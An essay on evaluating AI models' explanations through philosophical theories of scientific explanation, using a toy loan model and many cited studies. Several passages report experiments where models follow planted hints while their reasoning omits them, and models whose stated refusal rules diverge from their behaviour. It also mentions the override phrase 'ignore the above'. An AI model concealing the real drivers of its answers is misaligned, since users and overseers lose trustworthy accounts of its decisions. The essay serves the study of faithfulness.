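# Judging AI Models' Explanations by Theories of Scientific Explanation

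## What is being judged, and what a usable criterion must do

Philosophers' theories of scientific explanation are accounts of what distinguishes statements that explain something from equally true statements that only describe it. For example, a bird guidebook can be accurate on every page without explaining how any species came to look as it does. The modern debate dates from a 1948 paper by Carl Hempel and Paul Oppenheim, and philosophers have since proposed several rival theories without agreeing on one.

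The debate has become practical because AI models now give reasons for what they do. A user can ask a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, why it recommended a drug or turned down an application, and get a fluent answer. Researchers obtain other explanations from the computations inside the model. Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*, trace "explainable AI" as an organised field to a 2016 programme of the US defence research agency DARPA, and note that the European Union adopted a data-protection law in the same year with a "right to explanation" for automated decisions. Scholars dispute whether the law contains such a right. Yao (2021), in *Explanatory Pluralism in Explainable AI*, argues that even a firm right would be of little use without criteria for telling an adequate explanation from an inadequate one.

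Hempel and Oppenheim named the two parts of an explanation. The explanandum is the phenomenon that needs explaining or, strictly, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *20th Century Theories of Scientific Explanation*, the sentence describing it. The explanans is the set of statements offered to account for the phenomenon. If someone asks why a window shattered and hears that a rock hit it, the shattering is the explanandum and the rock's impact is the explanans.

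With an AI model, the explanandum may be a single decision or a pattern across many decisions. *From Explanations to Interpretability and Back* (Räz 2024) distinguishes explaining ŷ, a model's output on one input, from explaining F, the whole function from inputs to outputs. Hempel's theory already covered both a particular event, such as an oar looking bent in the water one afternoon, and a general fact, such as light obeying the law of refraction.

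### The example lender

An invented model of a lender illustrates the difference. It receives three yes/no facts about an applicant: whether income is high (H), whether debt is low (D), and whether the postcode is northern (N). It approves the loan when income is high and either debt is low or the postcode is northern (or both). In symbols, the rule is H ∧ (D ∨ N), where ∧ means "and" and ∨ means "or". The lender approves three of the eight possible applicants.

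| High income? | Low debt? | Northern postcode? | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | yes | approve |
| yes | yes | no | approve |
| yes | no | yes | approve |
| yes | no | no | refuse |
| no | yes or no | yes or no | refuse (four applicants) |

The applicant with high income, low debt and no northern postcode was approved because her income is high and her debt is low. That explanation is complete for her case, since she would have got the loan wherever she lived. The general rule "it approves people with high income and low debt" gets seven of the eight applicants right but leaves out the postcode. The postcode matters, since the lender approves two of the four northern applicants and only one of the four others. The applicant may care only about her own case, but a regulator who suspects regional discrimination wants the general pattern explained.

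### The kinds of explanation on offer

For real models, people offer at least five kinds of explanans, and they differ in where they come from and what they contain.

A chain of thought is the reasoning text that a model writes before its answer. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, give the example of a model finding the perimeter of a right triangle with legs of 5 and 12 cm. The model works out the third side, √(25 + 144) = 13, and then adds 5 + 12 + 13 to get 30. Writing the steps often helps the model reach the right answer, but that doesn't show that the steps record how it got there.

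A model gives a self-explanation after the fact when a user asks how or why it did something. Researchers at Anthropic asked Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the company's smaller models, to add 36 and 59, and then asked how it had done it. The model described the schoolbook method of adding digit by digit and carrying the one.

Feature attribution gives each part of the input a number for its share in the decision. For example, the lender approved the applicant with high income, high debt and a northern postcode. One common method, the Shapley value, reveals these three facts one at a time, measures how much each changes the probability of approval, and averages over all six orders. If all eight applicants are equally likely, income gets 0.42, postcode 0.29 and debt −0.08. The total is 5/8, the difference between certain approval and the lender's average approval rate of 3/8. The numbers rank the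 features but leave out the rule, so nobody could tell from them that the postcode counted only because the debt was high.

A circuit description names parts inside the model and shows how one drives the next. Anthropic's researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, and traced an internal feature for "Texas" that became active before the model produced "Austin". Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, stress that the traced path was only a hypothesis until the team intervened by replacing the Texas feature with one for California, and the model answered "Sacramento". However, the researchers traced the path in a substitute network that imitates the original, so it holds for the original only as far as the imitation is accurate.

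The newest kind of explanation is text generated from a model's activations, the long lists of numbers that carry its internal state from layer to layer. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train one copy of a model to put an activation into words and a second copy to rebuild the activation from those words alone. They applied the method to Claude Opus 4.6 at the end of a line of verse about someone who "saw a carrot and had to grab it". The generated text suggested that the model was already planning to end the next line with "rabbit". The researchers then rewrote the text to be about a mouse, turned both versions back into activations, and shifted the model's activations in the direction of the difference. The model changed its rhyme to match the rewritten text about half the time. The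 generated texts also contain falsehoods, such as naming a particular king when the passage mentioned only his dynasty.

### Plausible, faithful in behaviour, faithful in mechanism

Any of these explanations can convince a reader and still be wrong about the model. An explanation's plausibility is how convincing it seems to a reader, whether or not it is true, and depends on the audience and the presentation. Yao observes that an evaluator can assess how well an explanation produces understanding separately from whether it is true.

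Faithfulness concerns whether an explanation is true, and it comes in two grades. An explanation is behaviourally faithful when it agrees with what the model does, on changed inputs as well as the original one. It is mechanistically faithful when its steps match the steps the model computes. The sum 36 + 59 shows that an explanation can be faithful in the first sense but not the second. The carrying procedure yields 95 and gives the right result for every other sum, so it agrees with the model's answers wherever the model adds correctly. But the researchers found that the model uses lookup-table features, including one that amounts to "add something near 36 to something near 60", alongside features that calculate. The model's self-explanation did not mention lookup. Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, state that behavioural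 faithfulness is necessary but not sufficient for faithfulness to the internal computation.

Barez and colleagues break faithfulness down further, into four properties of a chain of thought:

- Each step is causally relevant, so that replacing it with its negation would alter the answer.
- The conclusion depends on the steps and does not come from some unstated source.
- The text discloses every critical cause, though it need not narrate every computation.
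- The reasoning is sound.

They call the four jointly necessary, yet concede that soundness is not strictly required, because a model can reason badly. The concession seems right. When a model reasons badly, someone checking it wants an accurate report of that reasoning, and a criterion that penalized such reports would reward models for making their reasoning look sounder than it was.

### How often the stated reason leaves out the real one

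Experiments with planted hints are the main evidence against assuming that a model's stated reasons are faithful by default. The experimenter adds a cue to the prompt, checks whether the answer moves towards the cue, and then reads the reasoning to see whether the model mentions it. Barez and colleagues had a language model classify 1,000 recent papers on chain of thought, and it classified 217 of them as basing a central claim on the assumption that stated reasons are faithful.

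Miles Turpin and colleagues ran the best-known early version in 2023, on GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0. They put worked examples before multiple-choice questions and ordered the options in the examples so that the correct one always had the same letter. The models then chose that letter more often on new questions, and accuracy fell by as much as 36% on a suite of tasks. Their chains of thought never mentioned the arrangement and instead gave long justifications for whichever option the models had picked. The survey *AI Deception* (2023) quotes Turpin's group on explanations "giving a false impression of the underlying drivers of their predictions", and classifies the behaviour as self-deception. That label assumes more about a model's inner life than the experiment can support, but the experiment does show a mismatch between the cause of an answer and the stated reason for it.

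Later models write far longer chains of thought because their developers train them to reason before answering. In 2025 Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested two such models with six types of hint. When a hint swayed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) extended the test to twelve models with publicly available weights and 498 questions, using hints that pointed to a wrong answer, for instance by attributing it to a Stanford professor. Models switched to the hinted answer in 10,276 cases. In those cases, ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash acknowledged the hint least often, at 39.7%, and DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale most often, at 89.9%. The rate also varied widely by type of hint, with models acknowledging a supposed earlier answer of their own in 35.5% of cases and a stolen answer key in 79.4%.

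These percentages are less reliable than they look. Young measured 74.8% for DeepSeek-R1, for which Chen's group had reported 39%, and attributes the difference to more explicit hints, possible updates to the model and a more lenient judge. Young's two automated judges gave overall rates of 69.7% and 82.6% on the same cases. The rates also depend on which text is checked. A rough keyword count found some mention of the hint in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the final answers. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and zero. A user who sees only the final answer therefore gets a much poorer explanation than one who can read the reasoning.

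More recent models still have this problem. In *CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation*, Dhoot, Hao and Roe (October 2026) tested eleven models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and several of Google's Gemini 3 series. They used questions that each model could usually answer correctly and put a wrong answer in a metadata tag as a hint. They measured the share of questions on which the model followed the hint without mentioning it, minus the share on which it would have picked that option anyway. The difference ranged from 0.03 for gpt-oss-120b to 0.38 for GPT-5.5. When the model had to work out the hint by calculation, the difference fell close to zero for most models.

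Planted hints are artificial, so Arcuschin and colleagues looked for the same failure under ordinary prompts. They wrote 4,834 pairs of questions of the form "Is X larger than Y?" and "Is Y larger than X?", where answering Yes to both or No to both is a contradiction, and collected ten answers to each question from each of 15 models. In one pair, they asked Gemini 2.5 Flash whether a river in India lies south of a salt flat in Argentina. It reasoned from the hemispheres and correctly said No in 198 of 200 runs. When asked whether the salt flat lies south of the river, it wrongly said No in 126 of 200 runs, arguing in one that "south of" means little between continents. A pair counted as unfaithful only if accuracy differed by at least 50 percentage points between the two versions and the errors followed a general bias towards Yes or No on that type of question. By that standard, GPT-4o-mini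 was unfaithful on 13% of pairs, DeepSeek-R1 on 0.37%, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended reasoning on 0.04%, which is two pairs. The researchers acknowledge that rewording a question might lead a model to recall different facts, but they also found traces of the bias in the models' internal states before the reasoning began. The failure therefore does occur under ordinary prompts, but it was rare in the better reasoning models of 2025.

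Models can also misjudge what their answers depend on. *I Don't Miss You, but I Do* (2026) describes tests in which models that read both images and text were given only one of the two. On a collection of film posters and plot summaries, models with reasoning switched on called the evidence insufficient for 24.1% of inputs, but restoring the missing image or text changed 78.4% of their answers.

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, dispute that the hint experiments are evidence of unfaithfulness. Those experiments take the cases where a hint flips the answer and score a chain of thought 1 if it contains the hint and 0 if it does not. Zaman and Srivastava object that this rule confuses an unfaithful text with an incomplete one, since any short narrative of a vast computation has to leave things out. On three small models, the rule classed at least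 80% of the chains of thought as unfaithful, but many of those passed other tests of faithfulness. For example, replacing the whole text with an ellipsis often changed the answer, so the text had influenced it. Repeated sampling also raised the chance that a professor's hint was mentioned at least once, to nearly 90% over 16 samples for one model, though it made little difference for hints in metadata.

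The objection succeeds against the strong reading, which holds that a missing hint proves the rest of the text was fabricated. It is less useful to a reader who wants to know why the model made its decision. Such a reader usually gets one explanation, not sixteen, and an explanation that omits the factor that flipped the decision is little help even if it is only incomplete. The dispute does show that "faithful" has no fixed meaning until someone specifies the test.

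### Four demands on a criterion

Anyone who grades explanations, or rewards a model for good ones, needs an explicit criterion. For a criterion to be usable, an evaluator must be able to compute or observe whether an explanation satisfies it. The criterion must also separate good explanations from bad ones, work without access to the true explanation, and still measure the same thing after developers train a model to satisfy it.

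"Matches the model's real reasoning" fails at once, since it names a goal and no procedure. It also presupposes knowledge that evaluators lack. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, start from the fact that the true causes of a model's behaviour are usually unknown. Hint experiments get round this by planting a cause, which confines them to causes that someone thought to plant. Karvonen and colleagues instead test what an explanation implies. Google's Gemma-3-27B had misread a short piece of code: it claimed that the call randomNum(10, 2) returns values from 2 to 9, when the true range is 2 to 11. The proposed explanation was that the parameter names, "max" and "min", had misled it. If so, neutral names should cure the error. With the names "a" and "b", the error fell from 26 runs in 30 to 1 in 30. Nobody needed to know the true cause beforehand to run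 that check, and a different result would have counted against the explanation. A pass is still not proof. The researchers themselves expect many of their explanations to be partly wrong, and they treat only the measured effects of the edits as ground truth. (An explanation's usefulness for predicting such effects goes by the name of counterfactual simulatability.)

A criterion can be computable and need no answer key, yet still fail to tell good explanations from bad ones. One example is the reconstruction score, which measures how well an activation can be rebuilt from the text generated from it. Šekrst and Geld argue that rebuilding the activation shows only that the text carries enough information to identify it; the text may still describe wrongly what the activation does. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports a direct test. The true account scored higher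 than accounts of other activations in all 320 comparisons. When the rivals were fluent texts about the same activation with one, two or four claims falsified, the true account scored higher only 56 to 64% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. A criterion therefore has to reject bad explanations that resemble the good one, because those are the ones that mislead people.

The demand about training is the hardest to meet, and it is already a practical concern. *Position* (2026), which argues for training language models to be self-consistent, proposes using tests of faithfulness as training objectives as well as measuring instruments. Such training rewards anything that raises the score, including behaviour the designers did not intend. In the case of reconstruction, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues note that their objective does not require the generated text to be readable, or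 even related in meaning to the activation. They rely on the model's starting point and a penalty for drifting from it to keep the text in plain English. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes a variant that receives twelve neighbouring activations at once. Its explanations copied on average 11.2 consecutive tokens (word fragments) from the original passage, against 2.8 for the standard version. Copying helps reconstruction, since a reconstructor that saw only the passage's last twelve tokens recovered 0.64 of the variation in the activations, compared with about 0.8 for the full system. Judging by their other evaluations, the researchers do not think this does much harm at present. Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) are more concerned. In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, they found across three families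 of models that training for reconstruction made the explanations more useful but also increased invented content and defects in the writing, and that a richer objective slowed this increase.

### Four accounts of explanation

Philosophers developed their accounts to say what an explanation is, and none of them had to consider an explainer that was being trained to meet their definition. Each account still suggests a criterion for judging explanations.

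Under Hempel's covering-law account, explaining an event means deriving it from at least one true general law and the particular conditions of the case. If the law is only statistical, the law and conditions together must make the event highly probable, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy.

In Michael Friedman and Philip Kitcher's unificationist account, explaining means deriving many facts from few patterns of argument. According to *Scientific Explanation and Natural Language* (Valentino and Freitas, 2022), the best explanation on this account is the one that covers the most phenomena, with ties going to the one that uses the fewest premises.

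In James Woodward's interventionist account, explaining an outcome means showing how it would change if someone changed its causes. As Yao summarizes the account, X causes Y if manipulating X changes Y's value or probability, and X provides a better explanation if it still affects Y under a wide range of background conditions.

On the mechanistic account, which Carl Craver developed for neuroscience, explaining an outcome means describing the parts, activities and organisation that produce it. Those parts may themselves be mechanisms, so a description at one level does not make a description at another redundant.

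## Covering laws: deriving the decision from a true general rule

Hempel and Oppenheim held that an explanation is an argument, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists the conditions it must meet. The explanandum (the sentence describing what is to be explained) must follow logically from the explanans (the sentences that explain it), and every sentence in the explanans must be true. At least one must be a law of nature, and the conclusion must not follow without it. For example, Newton's laws, together with the masses of the Sun and Mars and the planet's present position and velocity, entail where Mars will be a year from now. Philosophers call this the deductive-nomological model, "nomological" meaning roughly "lawful". In Hempel's view, such an argument helps people understand an event by showing that they should have expected it.

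The covering-law model depends on telling laws from generalizations that merely happen to be true. The law that gases expand when heated at constant pressure explains why a particular heated gas expanded. But if every member of the Greensbury School Board in 1964 was bald, that doesn't explain why a particular member was bald. Hempel never found a definition of the difference that satisfied him, and no later one has won general acceptance. For an AI model, though, the difference is fairly plain, because a lawlike rule has to hold for every input the model could receive. The rule that the example lender approves every high-income applicant isn't lawlike if it has held so far only because nobody with a high income, high debt and a postcode outside the north has applied.

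Since some laws are statistical, Hempel added an inductive-statistical model. If penicillin makes recovery from a streptococcus infection highly probable, and Jones took penicillin, those facts explain Jones's recovery even though they don't entail it. If the probability were below one half, they would not explain it. *Understanding XAI Through the Philosopher's Lens* (Mattioli, Cinà and Pelillo, 2024) notes that Hempel also required "maximal specificity", meaning that an explanation must take account of all the relevant knowledge available. A doctor who knows that Jones has a penicillin-resistant strain can't explain his recovery by the general recovery rate.

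Everyday explanations usually leave the law out. The philosopher Michael Scriven objected that someone can explain why an inkwell tipped over by saying that a knee hitting the desk caused it, without mentioning any law. Hempel replied that anyone who says "caused" tacitly claims that there is one. Whether or not he was right about ordinary speech, evaluators can use his idea to test an AI model's explanation by writing out the missing law. They can then check whether the law and the stated reason together entail the decision, and whether the law is true, meaning that all cases with that reason get that decision.

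If the stated reason for an approval is "high income", the explanation relies on an unstated law that the lender approves everyone with a high income. Four of the eight possible applicants have a high income, but the lender approves only three of them, so the law is false and the explanation fails. The law for "high income and low debt" covers only two applicants, but the lender approves both.

| Reason given for an approval | Applicants it covers | Of these, approved |
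|---|---|---|
| High income | 4 | 3 |
| High income and low debt | 2 | 2 |
| High income and northern postcode | 2 | 2 |
| High income, low debt and northern postcode | 1 | 1 |

The statistical version is more lenient. If all eight applicants are equally likely, a high income makes approval 75% probable. That is above one half, but Hempel wanted the probability to be as close to 1 as possible.

### Minimal sufficient reasons

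Researchers in logic-based explainability, a field that applies automated theorem-proving to machine-learning models, have an exact version of this test. A sufficient reason for a decision is a set of facts about the input that guarantees the decision, whatever the rest of the input is. Formally, for a model *f* and an input *x*, a set *S* of features is a sufficient reason if *f*(*x*ₛ; *z*) = *f*(*x*) for every assignment *z* of values to the features outside *S*, where *x*ₛ means the features in *S* with the values they have in *x*. The reason is minimal if, after removing any feature from *S*, the remaining features no longer guarantee the decision. *ExplAIner* (2026) lists other names for sufficient reasons, including "abductive explanation" and "prime implicant".

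In *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (2026), an explanation is a set of facts that, together with a logical encoding of the model, entails the prediction. This closely resembles Hempel's account, with the encoding in place of the laws and the facts in place of the particular conditions. *Explainability is NOT a Game* (2023) observes that each minimal sufficient reason can also serve as an if-then rule, which is the covering law for that decision.

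*Beyond Explaining Predictions* (2026) describes the usual way to find a minimal reason. The procedure starts from the complete input and removes one fact at a time. After each removal, a solver (a program for logical problems) searches for a way to fill in the missing values that changes the decision. If it finds none, the fact was unnecessary and stays out; otherwise, the fact goes back in.

One applicant has a high income, low debt and a northern postcode. The procedure can drop the debt from the reason, because the lender approves everyone with a high income and a northern postcode. It can't drop the postcode as well, because the solver would then find a high-income applicant whom the lender refuses. It also has to keep the income, since the lender refuses northern applicants without a high income. The result is "high income and northern postcode". If the procedure had tried to remove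 the postcode first, it would have ended with "high income and low debt", which is also correct and minimal.

*Concisely Explaining the Doubt* (2026) points out that the reasons for one decision can also differ in size. An applicant with none of the three advantages has one minimal reason for refusal with a single fact (no high income) and another with two (high debt and a postcode outside the north). Researchers therefore distinguish between a minimal reason, from which no fact can be removed, and a minimum reason, which has the fewest facts.

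A decision can have several minimal reasons, and this matters to anyone who grades explanations. A regulator who suspects regional discrimination wants to know about the postcode, but for the applicant with all three features, an explanation citing only income and debt passes the test. A lender that wanted to look fair could report a reason that omits the postcode whenever one was available. The regulator would have to ask for all the minimal reasons, which takes more computation.

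The case for such strictness is that looser methods can produce explanations that don't distinguish between decisions. Marques-Silva (2022), in *Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning*, mentions an explanation that was consistent with both an approved and a declined bank loan. The survey also shows that even models people consider readable need explaining. In one decision tree trained on tic-tac-toe positions, the path to a prediction contains five tests, but the values of two squares guarantee the result, so an explanation that listed the whole path would include three irrelevant facts.

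This kind of guarantee covers only the decision. *Beyond Explaining Predictions* notes that two inputs can share a sufficient reason and a predicted class while the model is much more confident about one than the other.

### Rules that hold most of the time

Strict sufficiency often demands a long list of facts. *Unifying Formal Explanations* (Bassan, Huang and Katz, 2026) therefore also studies a probabilistic version, in which the decision must stay the same with probability at least δ when the remaining features vary at random. Setting δ to 1 gives back the strict definition, provided that every input has some chance of occurring. The probabilistic version is close to Hempel's statistical model and shares the difficulty that led him to require maximal specificity, which is that adding a true and relevant fact can make an explanation worse. Suppose the lender approves an applicant with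 a high income, high debt and a northern postcode. Given only the high income, the probability of approval is 3/4. Adding the high debt lowers it to 1/2, and adding the postcode as well raises it to 1. If a model is deterministic, the probability given every relevant fact is always 0 or 1, so an intermediate probability reflects what the explanation leaves out.

Anchors, which Marco Ribeiro and colleagues introduced in 2018, are rules of this looser kind. An anchor describes a region around the input, such as "income above 50,000 and debt below 5,000", in which the model nearly always makes the same decision. Its precision is the share of cases in the region that get that decision, and its coverage is the share of all cases that fall in the region. For the lender, "high income" has a precision of 75% and a coverage of 50%, and adding "low debt" raises the precision to 100% but lowers the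 coverage to 25%.

Dasgupta, Frost and Moshkovitz (2022), in *Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness of Local Explanations*, generalized precision into two measures that apply to many kinds of explanation. Consistency is the probability that two cases with the same explanation get the same decision. Sufficiency is the probability that another case gets the same decision as the explained one if the explanation is true of it, even if the explainer gave that case a different explanation. For anchors, sufficiency equals precision. Their example is a classifier that labels a photograph "savannah" because it "contains a zebra". This explanation is fully sufficient only if every photograph with a zebra gets that label, including one whose label the explainer attributed to a baobab tree.

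Sufficiency is a better test of a covering law than consistency, because an explainer with access to the decision can always achieve consistency by attaching one phrase to each outcome. Suppose an explainer gives "high income" for the three applicants the lender approves and "not creditworthy" for the five it refuses. Its consistency is perfect, because everyone who received the same explanation got the same decision. But one of the refused applicants also has a high income, so the sufficiency of "high income" is only 3/4.

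Dasgupta and colleagues tested the measures on a simple model that classified film reviews as positive or negative. An explainer that highlighted the word with the most weight in the model scored 0.69 for consistency and 0.71 for sufficiency. Anchors scored 0.54 and 0.61, and an explainer that always highlighted the first word scored 0.37 and 0.48. They also tested an explainer that highlighted the entire review. Both of its estimated scores were zero because no explanation occurred twice, so the estimator had nothing to compare. By definition, its true scores should be perfect, since identical reviews get the same classification.

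That result points to a limit on what anyone can learn by collecting explanations. The researchers prove that when every case has its own explanation, two explainers can agree on any finite sample even if one scores perfectly and the other scores 0.5. Language models' self-explanations rarely match word for word, so the limit applies to them. One remedy is to group similar explanations. For SHAP, a popular method based on Shapley values, rounding the scores coarsely raised estimated consistency on census records from 0.02 to 0.95. Another remedy is to write new inputs to which the explanation applies and run the model on them.

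All these scores depend on which cases occur. Dasgupta and colleagues split the census records into two populations with different shares of high earners. Anchors had the highest consistency in one population (0.93) and SHAP in the other (0.89). A rule can therefore score well in one population and badly in another, as an accidental generalization would. A strict sufficient reason doesn't have this weakness, because it must also hold for inputs nobody has submitted yet.

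### The hexed salt and the flagpole

Philosophers soon found arguments that meet Hempel's conditions but explain nothing. Henry Kyburg imagined table salt that someone had hexed by touching it with a witch's wand. All hexed salt dissolves in water, and this salt is hexed, so it dissolves. The derivation is valid and the generalization has no exceptions, but the hex has nothing to do with why the salt dissolves. In Wesley Salmon's version, a man takes birth control pills and does not become pregnant. Salmon concluded that irrelevant premises ruin explanations, even though they do no harm in arguments.

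An irrelevant fact can be added to the explanation of a lender's approval in the same way. "Her income is high, her debt is low and her first name begins with J" entails the approval, as the first two facts alone do. The rule's precision is still 100%, and neither consistency nor sufficiency has to fall. Coverage falls because few applicants have that initial, but it wouldn't if everyone shared the irrelevant property, as when someone has hexed all the salt in the world. Requiring minimality excludes the irrelevant property in both cases. The removal procedure drops the initial because the lender approves any applicant with high income and low debt, whatever their initial.

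This problem arises in practice. Dasgupta and colleagues compared two anchors for a 38-year-old farm worker whom a model had placed in the lower income group. The looser anchor applied to 7,438 records and was right for 95% of them. The stricter anchor was right for 98% but applied to only 1,690, and one of its conditions was that the record's sampling weight did not exceed 116,736. A sampling weight is roughly the number of people a census record represents. It should have no bearing on income, but the model may have used it. We can find out by removing the condition and searching for a changed prediction, but not from the precision score alone.

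Minimality has its own drawback, because it removes facts that are redundant in one case but relevant in general. For the applicant with all three features, either low debt or the postcode can be dropped as long as the other stays in.

The flagpole is a harder problem. Anyone can derive the length of a flagpole's shadow from the pole's height, the angle of the sun and the laws of optics, and the derivation explains the shadow. Anyone can also derive the pole's height from the length of the shadow, the angle and the same laws. That derivation meets the same conditions, but the shadow doesn't explain why the pole is as tall as it is. Similarly, everyone the lender approves has a high income, without exception, so "her income is high because the lender approved her" passes the derivation test, even though the approval doesn't explain her income.

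Sufficient reasons avoid this simple reversal because only inputs can appear in the reason and only the decision can be the conclusion. But they don't show whether one input explains another. A high income may keep an applicant's debt low, but a sufficient reason lists the two side by side. Measures that rely on observed cases are more likely to mistake a correlation for an explanation. If the savannah classifier responds to dry grass, and zebras in the photographs always stand on dry grass, then "contains a zebra" will score perfectly. Better statistics cannot fix this on their own. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that a chain in which A causes B and B causes C produces the same pattern of statistical dependence as a structure in which B causes both A and C.

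A language model's explanation can have the same problem as the flagpole example. In the planted-hint experiments, a cue in the prompt led the model to an answer, and the model wrote a justification that omitted the cue. The stated premises may well entail the answer. But if the model chose the answer first and then produced premises to fit it, the derivation reverses the order in which the model worked, and checking the argument's validity will not reveal this.

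### What a guarantee costs

Proving strict sufficiency for a neural network takes a lot of computation. *Explaining, Fast and Slow* (2025) notes that checking a single candidate reason is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case. The paper speeds up the work by merging neurons that behave alike. The resulting smaller network has a range of outputs that encloses the original's, so a guarantee for the smaller network also holds for the original. The removal procedure needs one check for each feature. Finding the smallest reason of all is much harder, because *n* features have 2ⁿ subsets. *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?* (Refaeli, Elboher and colleagues, 2026) explains that this search can require exponentially many checks.

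Additive models, in which each feature contributes to the score independently, are an exception. The lender's rule is equivalent to one that gives two points for a high income, one for low debt and one for a northern postcode, and approves at three. The applicant with all three advantages has four points, so they can lose one and still be approved. Leaving out the debt or the postcode risks one point, while leaving out the income risks two, so the smallest reasons are easy to find. For additive networks, the number of checks grows only in proportion to the number of features.

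Refaeli and colleagues studied models in which features interact, so that the effect of one depends on another. They proved that finding the smallest sufficient reason can be as hard as for a general network, even if each interaction involves no more than a small, fixed number of features. They found efficient methods for models whose interactions overlap little, and for a stricter test of sufficiency that lets an omitted feature take different values in different parts of the model at once. Any reason that passes the stricter test is sufficient, but it may not be the smallest. On nine benchmarks, their explanations were considerably smaller than those from the usual removal procedure. However, their definition of sufficiency requires the decision to stay the same only for inputs within a chosen distance of the original, so the resulting "law" may hold only in a small neighbourhood of that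 input.

Allowing exceptions can make the search harder. Bassan and colleagues report that finding even one minimal probabilistic reason is NP-hard for decision trees, although finding a strict one is not. As with the lender above, a further fact can lower the probability, so the procedure has no clear point at which to stop. They found that this difficulty disappears when the explanation covers the model's behaviour as a whole. For the lender, knowing the income gives an average score of 0.81 across all eight applicants, and knowing the debt as well raises it to 0.88. An extra feature never lowers this average, and Bassan and colleagues prove that a minimal set of features can therefore be computed efficiently for any model when the reference population is a fixed dataset. General explanations can thus take less computation to certify than explanations of single decisions.

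Marques-Silva warns against reading too much into worst cases, since modern solvers routinely decide logical formulas with millions of variables. That is a fair point about decision trees and random forests, but it is less reassuring for large language models, and none of these results concerns one. Even with faster solvers, a sufficient reason for an answer would probably have to include nearly the whole prompt if it had to hold however someone rewrote the rest, because a few added words ("ignore the above") can change almost any answer. Bassan and colleagues acknowledge a similar criticism of strict sufficient reasons in general, that they can become too large to be informative.

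### Whether language models follow the rules they state

An easier approach is to ask a language model to state its rule and then test the rule on many cases. Mittal (2026), in *Do LLMs Follow Their Own Rules?*, did this for safety policies. Four models answered questions about how they handle 45 categories of harmful request, including when they refuse and whether a fictional or professional context makes a difference. One of the four, DeepSeek-V3.1, then sorted all the answers into types. An "absolute" rule, for instance, commits the model to refusing every request in the category, which is the kind of universal generalization Hempel wanted. Mittal then sent the models test prompts in fresh conversations and measured how often their behaviour matched their stated rules.

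OpenAI's o4-mini matched its rules 80% of the time, GPT-4.1 55%, DeepSeek-V3.1 29% and Llama-3.3-70B 25%. Most mismatches occurred when a model claimed to refuse without exception and then complied. Llama had claimed absolute refusal in 36 of the 45 categories. Results were worse when the requests were reworded, with Llama refusing 56% of the original harmful prompts but only 19% of the reworded ones. Mittal left 13 categories out of o4-mini's score because the model's answers were too vague to yield a testable rule. A model that became vaguer through training would therefore look better on this measure, so an evaluator has to report the vague answers alongside the score.

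The figures need some caution. On the harmful prompts, every type of rule predicts refusal, so a model can score well by refusing often, and o4-mini's refusal rate was also 100% on a set of harmless prompts that merely look toxic. The study identified refusals mainly by searching for 48 phrases such as "I cannot", and may have missed refusals in unusual wording or in other languages. Mittal describes DeepSeek-V3.1 as external to the models under test, but it judged its own answers as well as those of the other three. The models date from 2024 and 2025. Still, these problems can't easily explain a gap between "never" and a refusal rate of 19%.

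On a narrower task, a language model did much better. *LLMs model how humans induce logically structured rules* (2025) describes a model that learned to classify objects from examples and then reported the rule it was using. On a sample of the more complex rules, the reported rule agreed with the model's classifications 95.5% of the time. On a set of simpler rules, the model found a rule equivalent to the correct one in only 44.1% of cases. An explanation can therefore be faithful, because it is true of the model, even when the model is wrong about the task.

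The two studies together suggest that a stated rule is more reliable when the task has few features and clear categories. Developers can also train models to state rules that predict their own behaviour. But whether the model or a person states the rule, it is only a conjecture about the model until someone tests it on new cases.

### Can a network's weights serve as the law?

If short rules are often false and sufficient reasons are hard to find, one might use the model itself as the law. Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher (2020) propose this in *What is Interpretability?*, as part of a broader thesis that complexity never makes a thing less explainable. They start from the point that if an event follows from a law, it also follows from any larger set of laws that together entail that law. Someone explaining why a steel ball rolled towards a magnet can add the friction of the table, the distance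 and a detailed theory of magnetic force. The explanation becomes harder to follow but is still a valid deduction from true laws.

Erasmus and colleagues apply the thesis to a medical network with 18 layers that classifies the density of breast tissue in mammograms. To explain one classification, they would list every weight in the network (the numbers set in training), every connection and the values of the pixels in the image. Together with the rule that the network assigns each image to the most probable class, this list entails the result. In their view, people who complain that accurate networks are unexplainable are really complaining that they can't understand the explanation. They apply this generous standard consistently, holding that a good derivation with an added remark about hexed salt is a markedly worse explanation but still an explanation. *Interpretability and Unification*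 (Erasmus and Brunet, 2022) defends the thesis against an objection from the unificationist account by arguing that less unifying explanations are still explanations.

In *Axe the X in XAI*, Páez replies that a list of weights isn't a law. Hempel insisted that laws have a general form, and he didn't count any statement equivalent to a finite list of particular facts as a law. Páez argues that a description of a trained network is such a list, because it states the values of particular weights in a particular network.

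This seems right as a reading of Hempel, but a small change can save the proposal if we move the weights from the laws to the particular conditions. The general premise is then that any network with this architecture and these weights would turn any given input into a certain output. The particular facts are that the hospital's network has those weights and that it received this image. The premise is true and general, and the derivation needs it. A strict follower of Hempel could still object to it because it is mathematics and not a law of nature. But it holds for every image the network could receive, including images nobody has taken, and that is what matters for judging a model's explanations. Biologists and economists also explain things with generalizations of limited scope, and philosophers disagree about whether to call those laws.

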